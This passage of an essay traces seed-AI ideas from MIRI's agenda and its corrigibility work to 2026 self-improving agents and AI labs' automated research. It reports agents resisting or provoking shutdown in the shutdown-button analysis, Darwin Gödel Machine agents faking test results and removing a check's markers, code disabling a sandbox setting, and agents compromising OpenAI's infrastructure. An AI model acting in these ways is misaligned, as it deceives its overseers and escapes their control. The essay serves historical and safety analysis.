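| Whose problems the research addresses | "An intelligent system embedded within reality" | "Almost any sufficiently advanced AI system" |
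| How much the theory would help in designing aligned systems | It would make this "drastically easier" | It would make this "markedly easier" |
| Name of the section on goals | "The Value Learning Problem" | "Value Specification" |

The fourteen problems stayed the same, and so did nearly all of the section on successors. One edit to that section corrected the first version's description of a system that will "attain self-modification through superintelligence", which has the two terms reversed.

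The later wording fits a second reading, in which the agenda concerns any very capable agent, however it came about. Soares defended this reading in *MIRI's Approach* (2015), a post written during a fundraiser. He said that MIRI focused on AI written as new software rather than copies of human brains, but did not distinguish between kinds of software. He expected its results to help with future systems "regardless of their architecture". MIRI explained on its web page for the agenda that it concentrated on basic theory because little was known about how future systems would be designed.

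The second reading describes most of the problems better, but the first explains why Soares and Fallenstein thought this set would be enough to start with. The plan must at some point rely on an AI to do the rest of the work, because three people could not be expected to do it.

### What became of the older ideas

Neither version of the agenda compares itself with CFAI or LOGI, but most of their main ideas have some counterpart in it:

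| Idea in 2001 and 2002 | Counterpart in 2014 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| An AI keeps its goals because it predicts what a changed version would do (CFAI) | Vingean reflection | The AI can't predict a smarter successor in detail and needs another reason to trust it |
| An AI accepts correction because it is unsure of its supergoals (CFAI) | Corrigibility | Uncertainty about goals is no longer enough |
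| An AI learns what Friendliness is from what its programmers tell it (CFAI) | Value learning | The AI learns from examples and from a model of the people it serves |
| A mind has many parts on five levels (LOGI) | Idealised agents, often with unlimited computing power | There is no design for a mind |
| Programmers gradually hand over the work of improvement (LOGI) | Research that people can't delegate | The handover becomes a test of which problems to study first |
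| One AI goes from below human level to far above it in weeks or hours (CFAI) | Systems that "create or attain" superintelligence | There is no stated speed and no single project |

The first row is the closest match. CFAI's argument is weakest for the rewrites that make a seed AI more intelligent, which are the ones that matter most, because of the Vingean principle.

Soares and Fallenstein also adopted Omohundro's claim that agents tend to protect their goals, and they treated this tendency mainly as a danger, because an AI with bad goals would resist its programmers. They therefore needed a design for an AI that keeps its goals when it rewrites itself but lets its programmers change them. An AI could do both if its willingness to be corrected also survived the rewriting, but nobody knew how to specify that willingness.

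LOGI has the weakest counterpart in the agenda. Soares and Fallenstein set aside the mental mechanisms it describes and look for an ideal that such mechanisms could approximate. They use chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because its moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, don't follow necessarily from one another. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching through every possible continuation. No computer can finish that search, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts were supposed to approximate.

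Soares looked for such gaps by asking what programmers still couldn't do if the task were much easier. He imagined a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and some robotic factories, with the single goal of making as much diamond as possible. Programmers know in principle how to make such a computer win any game in which a tamper-proof box gives the score. It can try every possible program as an explanation of the box, discard those that don't fit, and act to get the highest predicted score. No such box exists for diamond, so the computer has to identify the diamonds in its own model of the world, and nobody could say how to program that even with unlimited computing power.

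This overlaps with LOGI in one place. The diamond problem is a version of Yudkowsky's complaint about the bare label "light bulb", applied to the AI's goals instead of what it can think about.

The agenda is much more cautious about takeoff than CFAI. Soares and Fallenstein say the research would be useful whether smarter-than-human systems arrive in ten years or a hundred. They cite Bostrom's view that an intelligence explosion is especially likely if an AI can acquire more hardware, improve its software or design new hardware, but they don't estimate how long it would take. In 2015 Soares wrote that MIRI made no strong claims about how quickly AI would reach superintelligence. Soares and Fallenstein did keep the rule that CFAI drew from its worst case, that the theory has to come first because people may not get a second try.

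### The shutdown problem

The sharpest break with 2001 is over correction. In CFAI, Yudkowsky expected an AI with roughly good but uncertain goals to want its programmers' safeguards, and he called this unity of will. He was also one of the four authors of a paper that treats the same cooperation as an unsolved problem. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it does at least the following:

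- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

They argue that uncertainty about goals doesn't produce this behaviour. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction and let it work out what satisfies people. The programmers assume that if it does something alarming, they can tell it they are dissatisfied. The AI may instead investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. Although it is unsure which drug to use, it has no doubt that it should maximise satisfaction, so it will resist when the programmers try to switch it off.

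This doesn't quite refute CFAI, because Yudkowsky had also warned that uncertain supergoals were unsafe by themselves, and he wanted the AI to treat its entire design, including its way of learning goals, as the work of fallible people. Soares and colleagues still wanted a system that "somehow understands that it may be flawed", but they admitted that they were not even close to describing one formally. CFAI had described this ability in words and expected programmers to be able to build it, whereas by 2015 Yudkowsky and his colleagues were looking for a formal definition.

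The technical agenda kept CFAI's distrust of rules added to restrain an AI. A penalty for deception gives an AI a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the penalty doesn't cover. The agenda compares this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil, which it rejects as a solution. Yudkowsky had called this problem the Adversarial Swamp in 2001, when he believed he knew how to avoid it.

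To make progress, MIRI studied the crudest form of correction, a button that shuts the agent down. The agent should shut down if someone presses the button, and do its normal work if no one does. It should not prevent or cause the press, and any successors it builds should also shut down in response to the button.

The obvious design gives the agent one goal while the button is unpressed and another, to shut down, once somebody presses it. The trouble lies in how much the second goal is worth. Suppose normal work is worth 100 points and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. By some trick that makes its normal work worth 5 points less, the agent can change that chance to 10% or to 90%. Its expected scores are:

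| Value of shutting down | No trick | Trick that makes a press unlikely | Trick that makes a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | **86.5** | 18.5 |
| 100 | **100** | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 500 | 300 | 135.5 | **459.5** |

An agent that values being shut down too little will use resources to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. If it values shutdown too much, it will use resources to get them to press it, and if it can't reach the button itself, it might do something harmful on purpose so that the programmers shut it down.

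Only the middle row gives the right behaviour, and the balance won't last. If the agent has a stroke of luck and its normal work becomes worth 200, it again has a reason to protect itself. Stuart Armstrong's technique, utility indifference, adjusts the balance automatically. After a press, the agent receives a correction:

correction = expected value of normal work if nobody presses − expected value of shutting down if somebody does

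With this correction, the agent's expected score is the same whether or not the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues proved that the corrected agent will not give up any of its normal work to change the chance of a press, and that it shuts down when the button is pressed.

According to *Utility indifference*, an entry on the explainer site Arbital, a full solution would also have to make the AI want to keep the switch and its function, even if the AI can modify itself. The technique fails to do this, which matters for a seed AI because it is designed to modify itself.

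Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a building site and writes the software for its heavy machinery. Suppose that making the software obey the shutdown button takes a little longer, which lowers the project's value from 100 points to 99. If the agent skips this work, the machines will keep running after the button is pressed, which scores −1,000 under the shutdown goal instead of 0. The correction for skipping the work is 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100, which brings the score after a press back up to 100. Doing the work scores 99 whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent therefore skips it, and would do so however little time this saved and however much harm the machines might do.

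The same applies when the agent rewrites its own code. It won't give up anything to keep its shutdown behaviour, so after a few rewrites the shutdown button might no longer work.

The technique also gives the agent a reason to make sure the button is pressed when its luck is bad. Suppose a coin toss earns it 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, its expected score is 10, because the button now goes unpressed only on heads, and the correction makes a press worth the same as no press. Soares and colleagues thought a different kind of hypothetical reasoning might fix this. They were less hopeful about fixing the building site problem, because compensating the agent for what it would lose by shutting down is central to the technique. Armstrong's version avoids that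 failure, but the agent then acts as if it had false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

It isn't clear how an agent with a shutdown button should behave. If it works as it would without the button, it will make no effort to keep the button working. If it must put keeping the button working above everything else, it may use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. It is also unclear what "shut down" means for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, while taking the building apart first could keep the agent running for days.

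Soares and colleagues used such buttons as a small model of a larger problem and didn't plan to install them. They concluded that even the small problem was "wide-open". Their result concerns only agents that maximise expected utility, and they suggested that a solution might have to abandon that framework. But Yudkowsky had used the same framework to explain why an AI would keep its goals, so unity of will had failed in the setting where his argument for it was clearest.

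### Whether the work would matter

Soares and Fallenstein knew that the research might turn out to be irrelevant. In a section of the first version, they called this a hazard of any work done in advance, but argued that starting early was still wiser than leaving all the theory to the last minute. Readers on LessWrong raised more specific objections in the discussion of *MIRI's technical research agenda*. One doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before there were capable machines to study, and found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Soares agreed that a prototype would be valuable, but none of the right kind existed, and he thought it imprudent to wait for one.

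Mark Friedenbach thought there were several, including CogPrime, Goertzel's design for general intelligence. He asked how far such projects would have to get before MIRI took an interest. Soares answered that he saw them as "useful tools with little chance of becoming seed AGIs". So people at MIRI still used the old term when the agenda came out, even though the agenda itself avoided it, and Soares still expected general AI to begin with something like a seed AGI.

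Friedenbach's deeper objection was that general intelligence may have no ideal form. The human mind is a collection of rules of thumb and ways of learning new ones, and it works without a rigorous method for imagining what would have happened otherwise. People's goals also drift, so he suspected that a humanlike intelligence with permanently fixed goals was a contradiction in terms.

Yudkowsky would have agreed with much of this when he wrote LOGI. Soares replied with the view Yudkowsky later came to hold, that aeroplanes don't need feathers. Soares accepted that people might get general intelligence by piling up rules of thumb, but thought the result was much more likely to be unFriendly. The reply is reasonable, though it doesn't show that the theory he wanted exists. Aircraft designers could at least measure lift, and as Friedenbach remarked, many people had looked for a general theory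 of intelligence that a computer could use and failed to find one.

Friedenbach also thought that MIRI's choices "only really make sense as priorities in a hard-takeoff future", which is too strong. An AI that improves slowly can still have the wrong goals and a reason to hide them, and the arithmetic about the shutdown button doesn't depend on speed. He has a better case against doing the theory first. If takeoff is slow, people will have years to experiment on systems nearly as capable as the dangerous ones, and what they learn may be more useful than theory developed before those systems existed.

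Jacob Cannell made a similar case in the comments on *MIRI's Approach*. He compared machine learning to computer graphics, where everything is an approximation and people judge new techniques by trying them. He suggested testing safety early on a population of a hundred childlike AIs and letting the safest designs spread as the population grows smarter. One answer appears in a footnote to the *Corrigibility* paper: an AI that knows what its programmers want may behave that way only until it is too powerful for them to correct. Tests on weak AIs would then select for good behaviour under supervision. They would still catch many other faults, and Cannell was right that the agenda made little use of such tests.

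Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, questioned the Jupiter-sized computer. He wrote that assuming unlimited computing power could draw attention to the wrong part of a problem, even if it might not make the problem harder. An AI with infinite resources can replace its everyday picture of the world with a single model of every particle, and then has to search that model for its diamonds. A limited AI would switch between several models and would have to keep "carbon" meaning the same thing in each. Sotala expected ordinary AI researchers to solve that problem anyway, because any general AI would need a solution.

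Soares's best historical example was the expert systems of the 1970s, which applied large collections of hand-written rules. He said their builders could have concluded that intelligence was too messy for theory, but would have been wrong, because Judea Pearl and others later worked out how to reason with networks of probabilities. Cannell replied that Pearl's methods had quickly displaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were now replacing them almost everywhere else.

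Cannell correctly predicted that capable AI would come from training neural networks. Developers built today's systems that way, without solving the problems on MIRI's list. This is consistent with the agenda, since Soares and Fallenstein had warned that poorly understood methods might be good enough to produce superintelligence, and doubted only that anyone could align the result. But the agenda has little on how to make a trained network follow a better theory of decisions, or how to check that it does. Programmers who write an AI's reasoning themselves can put such a theory into it directly, but those who train a network need both.

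Theory can also speed up work on AI that isn't aligned. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that their research might make intelligent systems in general easier to build, but argued that it would help much more with aligned ones. In 2015, Soares gave an example that was awkward for this argument, because the theory had encouraged people to start building. He praised Hutter and Legg's work on ideal agents, and reported that DeepMind's founders had counted the completion of Legg's thesis among four signs that the time was right to start working on general AI.

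In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to the model of AI behind this work, a single rational agent with a utility function, which began as an idealised picture of human decision makers. By then MIRI had already widened its work with a second agenda (Taylor et al., 2016), which covered systems that learn from data and built its eight research areas around error tolerance and value specification. The second agenda did not take up the first's question of how an AI can trust its smarter successor.

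## 2015 to 2026: How AI that improves AI compares with a seed AI

MIRI's second agenda was about systems that learn from data, and the most capable AI of the following decade was of this kind. A large language model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude is a network of simple arithmetic units, connected by billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Programmers write code that runs an enormous amount of text through the network and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of the next word. Later training rewards it for doing tasks well. Almost all of the finished model's abilities are in the weights rather than in this code, and nobody can read the weights the way a programmer reads a program.

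This makes the old definition of a seed AI awkward to apply. A language model can read the code that trained it and often suggest a faster version, but that code explains little about the model's abilities. Somebody has to run the training again on many expensive chips to get a smarter model out of better training code. In LOGI, Yudkowsky expected programmers to design an AI's senses, concepts and thoughts level by level. Training produced working substitutes for much of this without anyone designing them.

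### MIRI gives up on the theory

In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI had started new research that involved more programming, and that it would keep most of the results private. The research aimed to find a new foundation for AI that people could understand better than trained networks. Two years later MIRI reported that this work had largely failed, and that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that MIRI would put policy and public communication before research, because alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI, which was founded to build a seed AI, was now campaigning for governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI.

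Yudkowsky had meanwhile decided that AI could become dangerous with less self-improvement than he used to think. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without changing its own code. Within three days it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky wrote that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, and that reality had turned out more extreme than his side of the debate with Hanson. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he cites a later version of the program to argue that AI won't stop at the human level just because it runs out of human examples.

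That supports his warning but weakens his original forecast. In 2008 he had said it would count against his analysis if an AI that mostly didn't modify itself rose smoothly past the human level. Language models come close to fitting that description. Companies have trained a series of models that went from weak to better than most professionals at many tasks, and none of them got there by rewriting itself. It remains unclear whether progress will stay smooth once models do a large share of the research.

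### Research without a self

Drexler argued in 2019 that AI technology as a whole could improve recursively without any system that modifies itself. AI research consists of tasks such as writing code, running experiments and comparing results, and developers can automate these one at a time with separate tools, which he called services. Automating each task speeds up the development of better tools, including tools for research.

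In machine translation, for example, one program could collect texts, another could propose changes to the translator, and a third could measure whether the changes helped. Improving any of these programs would improve the translator and, in time, the other programs. None of them needs access to its own code or a goal beyond its own job. This is close to the tool Billy Brown wanted in 1998, and it answers one of Yudkowsky's objections to that tool. He had asked how a program with no view of itself could document its own redesign. In Drexler's scheme it doesn't have to, because other programs redesign it.

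Drexler thought people could guide and monitor such a system from outside the research loop, so oversight need not slow it down. He also expected strongly self-modifying agents to lose their usefulness as they became easier to build, because superintelligent services would already exist by then.

He was right that the work would be spread across a research process. But the companies trained general-purpose models instead of many narrow tools, and ran thousands of copies as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. The same model may write the code, run the experiment and judge the result. Unlike a narrow translation tool, a general agent may be able to interfere with its own testing unless someone prevents it.

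### Two programs that do rewrite themselves

Some researchers have built small systems much closer to the old definition. In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues published the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which begins with a short program they called the "seed improver". Given some code and a way to score it, the seed improver prompts a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Since the seed improver is also code, it can run on itself. Zelikman and colleagues scored each new improver by how well it improved solutions to other problems.

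This worked with GPT-4 as the language model. They took an improver developed on one problem and tested it on five new ones. One was 3-SAT, where the task is to find values that make a logical formula true. Solutions from the seed improver scored about 21%, and those from the rewritten improver about 75%. On another problem, a variant of assigning facilities to locations, the score rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the rewritten improvers got worse. Yudkowsky had warned in LOGI that a loop of this kind can't get going from an unintelligent core, and in these tests, whether the loop made the improver better or worse depended on the language model.

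The model itself never changed, so Zelikman and colleagues said this was not full recursive self-improvement. They also checked how often the rewritten code switched off a setting meant to confine it. GPT-4's code did this in fewer than one in 200 attempts, and warning the model about the danger made no clear difference.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the proofs in Schmidhuber's design with tests. It starts with a single coding agent, made of a fixed language model and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The system picks a task the agent failed, works out what change might have helped, and has the agent make that change to its own program. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins an archive along with its test score. In later rounds, the system favours parents that score well and have few descendants, but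 it chooses from the whole archive, so a mediocre agent can still become the ancestor of a good one.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of real software bugs from the SWE-bench test, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains came from sensible, ordinary changes, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or trying several solutions and choosing between them. One run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

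Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so the improver never got better. In LOGI's terms, this is weak self-improvement. This version still reached about 39% on SWE-bench, so a constant improver accounted for 19 points of the 30-point gain, and letting the improver get better added the other 11. This is one of the few direct measurements of strong self-improvement, and the effect is real but modest. Another version, which kept no archive and always built on the latest agent, reached only about 23%.

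Some agents also claimed to have run tests that they had not run, so Zhang and colleagues added a check that looked for this in the logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the check relied on. Eurisko's H59 had gamed Lenat's scores in much the same way four decades earlier.

Later systems tried to relax constraints that people had set by hand. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Schmidhuber and colleagues described in late 2025, starts from the finding that an agent's own test score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so it chooses parents by the results of their whole family line. This is the factor *k* on a small scale, since an improvement may raise today's score without leading to further improvements. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang and colleagues let the system edit the procedure that proposes changes, which people had written in the earlier machine.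 They also applied the system to other jobs, such as reviewing scientific papers.

In all of these systems, the language model stays fixed while the program around it changes, which seriously limits how much they can improve. By the end of 2025, newly trained models scored around 80% on SWE-bench with simple tools, well above anything the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved by rewriting the program around an older model. Most of the intelligence is in the model's weights, so a self-improvement loop has to include training to make a significant difference.

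### Agents in the laboratory

That larger loop includes the AI companies, where models now do much of the work of developing the next models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides this work into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. Agents have progressed further in engineering than in research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gave an unusually detailed account of this. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. This figure counts the time agents ran, whether or not they produced anything useful. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that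 would take a person four to eight hours.

The November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents finish a delegated task without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers had changed what they delegated, so part of the rise may come from people learning which tasks to hand over.

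These rates explain why people are still so involved. Suppose a project needs five consecutive tasks of two to four hours each, and success on each is independent. An agent with a 46% success rate per task would complete all five unaided about 2% of the time. At March's rate, it would have done so about once in 1,500 attempts, so the chance is still low but has risen about thirtyfold.

The agents' success varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running finished models. The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgment. They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights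 for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Codex's contribution to those insights is the closest thing in these accounts to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating whether any of this makes AI progress faster. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

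Anthropic's figures, which The Rundown AI reports, allow a rough check of METR's central estimate. In August Claude led 26% of the company's research and development, compared with less than 1% six months before. "Led" means it did most of a task from a broad instruction, under supervision, and the figures rely partly on Claude's own ratings. If Claude had done that 26% instantly and nothing else had changed, the company would have worked only about 1.35 times as fast. So METR's estimate makes sense only if AI also speeds up much of the work that people lead, or lets them do work they would have skipped. Both are plausible, but neither is easy to confirm from outside, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. invertedpassion (2026) adds in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had an interest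 in showing an acceleration.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the assessment as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. This isn't absurd, since the assessment found nothing obvious that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But METR has measured only one speedup, a factor of 1.9, which means getting next year's models about six months early. An explosion would require those models to speed up research again by a similar factor, and the models after them to do the same, raising the pace to 3.6 and then 6.9 times the original.

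### Choosing the next experiment

An AI that writes code quickly still wastes its computer time if it runs the wrong experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure how well models choose and interpret experiments, separately from how well they code. They gave each model eight open-ended problems of the kind AI companies work on, such as selecting training data. The model could only describe experiments and interpret the results, while a second model, which was the same in every attempt, wrote and ran all the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, at least two to a problem, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard for judging the models.

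The main measure is how much computing it takes to reach a given score. If an expert needs 40 hours and a model needs 20, the model's rating is 2. GPT-4, from 2023, has a rating of 0.03, and Claude Opus 5.5 has a rating of 2.3, with an uncertainty range from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' rating doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since.

Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the final scores after the full 40 hours. Relative to the expert's, these doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration, which looks less like the beginning of a takeoff than the previous result does. The two findings are compatible if more computing brings diminishing returns. For example, if each doubling of computer time adds one point to the score, a researcher who is four times as efficient ends up only two points ahead. For a seed AI the final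 result matters more, since a loop needs better successors and not just ones that require less computing, although an AI company can also use the computing it saves to run more experiments.

None of the 540 classified final submissions contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts invented nothing either, and most of their submissions also combined known methods, so these results don't show that the models can't invent anything. Forty hours on one chip may just be a poor setting for inventions.

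A weakness in how the models interpreted their results seems more telling. The strongest human experts measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. A self-improving system with this habit will accept some changes that looked better only by chance, which is the testing problem Yampolskiy worried about.

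The problems also came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or slightly more, although four problems are too few to be sure of this. Models do worse still when no score exists. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. This gap is a problem for Soares and Fallenstein's hope that an early AI will do the remaining safety research. If AI gets good at measurable research first, it will speed up the development of more capable models before it can be trusted to judge how to make them safe.

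### Where this falls on LOGI's scales

Yudkowsky's four stages from 2002 fit the present surprisingly well in some places:

| Scale in LOGI | Closest stage in late 2026 | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of code | 3 | Agents invent variations on known algorithms and test them against a score, but cannot explain how a model's weights produce its abilities |
| Kind of self-improvement | 3, with signs of 4 | People still supply most new kinds of idea, but Codex contributed to key insights for training a successor |
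| Share of the work | Between 3 and 4 | Agents do a significant part of the work, and people still choose the direction |

LOGI uses "self-encapsulation" for an AI reworking parts of itself that it already made. Something similar also happens at AI companies, where agents write much of the code used to train models and the resulting models then revise that code.

The fit is worst where the stages assume one AI with one body of code. People trained Claude Opus 5.5 as a new network, with help from older ones that kept running unchanged, rather than having an earlier Claude modify itself. People also decide whether to release the new model, which doesn't need its predecessor's approval, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't come up in its original form. But people rely on existing models to grade and monitor newer ones, and as the newer ones get harder to check, that reliance starts to resemble the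 problem MIRI was working on.

The stages also depend on the AI understanding what a change to its code does to its mind. Today's systems can improve AI without this understanding. An agent can propose a new training method, try it on a small network and keep it if the score goes up, even if nobody knows why it works. Yudkowsky had described evolution in roughly these terms, as a designer that sees only results. Modern AI research involves far more foresight than evolution, but the way it shapes the inside of a network is still closer to breeding than to programming.

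Further progress is getting difficult to measure on any scale. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to test.

### Chips, rivals and the people in charge

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought he could build a seed AI on a cluster of ordinary computers. Shane Legg told him in 2008 that somebody else would get there first, and later co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report. The report treats recursive improvement as one of four routes from human-level AI to systems more capable than large organisations of people. The others are more computing power, new kinds of AI, and large groups of AIs working together, and several of the four could happen at once.

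In one estimate, recent growth in the effective computing used for AI has three factors. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on them, and better algorithms do about 3 times as much with the same computing. Together, these multiply effective computing by about 11 a year. Only the algorithmic factor is the kind of improvement a seed AI was supposed to make by rewriting its code. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic research, that factor would rise from 3 to 9, which would nearly make up for no growth in chips or spending. This assumes that algorithmic research doesn't itself need more and more computing for experiments. OpenAI expects computing to become a more important bottleneck as others disappear.

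In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini models to search for better algorithms, made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, but this shortened the whole training run by only about 1%. The result resembles the example of Engelbart's word processor, although AlphaEvolve can go on to improve other calculations, and Genewein and colleagues attribute most past progress in algorithms to small changes that add up.

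They explain that if AI speeds up AI research enough, growth could become hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself rises until, on paper, the quantity becomes infinite on a particular date. They call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, because real systems run into limits that bend the curve into an S. They don't claim to know where those limits are. They think models that help produce training data for later models are plausibly already part of such a loop.

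The growth has not stayed inside one project, either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have leading models built on broadly similar lines, as Hanson would have expected. But each keeps its best methods secret. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Companies would have no reason to do this unless discoveries could leak and a lead had value. Hanson seems right so far that rivals can keep up, but Yudkowsky's argument about a six-month lead would matter again if progress sped up a great deal.

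People can also still stop the process, at least in part. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The system was nowhere near able to prevent this, whereas CFAI had told designers to assume that nobody would get the chance to shut the AI down.

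A second intervention went less smoothly. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the company's reinforcement learning work used 59% less computing on Astra-class models, but researchers moved to other models, and the increased use of those made up for about 85% of the drop. Switching off one model in a company that has several mostly moves the research to the others, whereas a seed AI would have been a single program that somebody could switch off.
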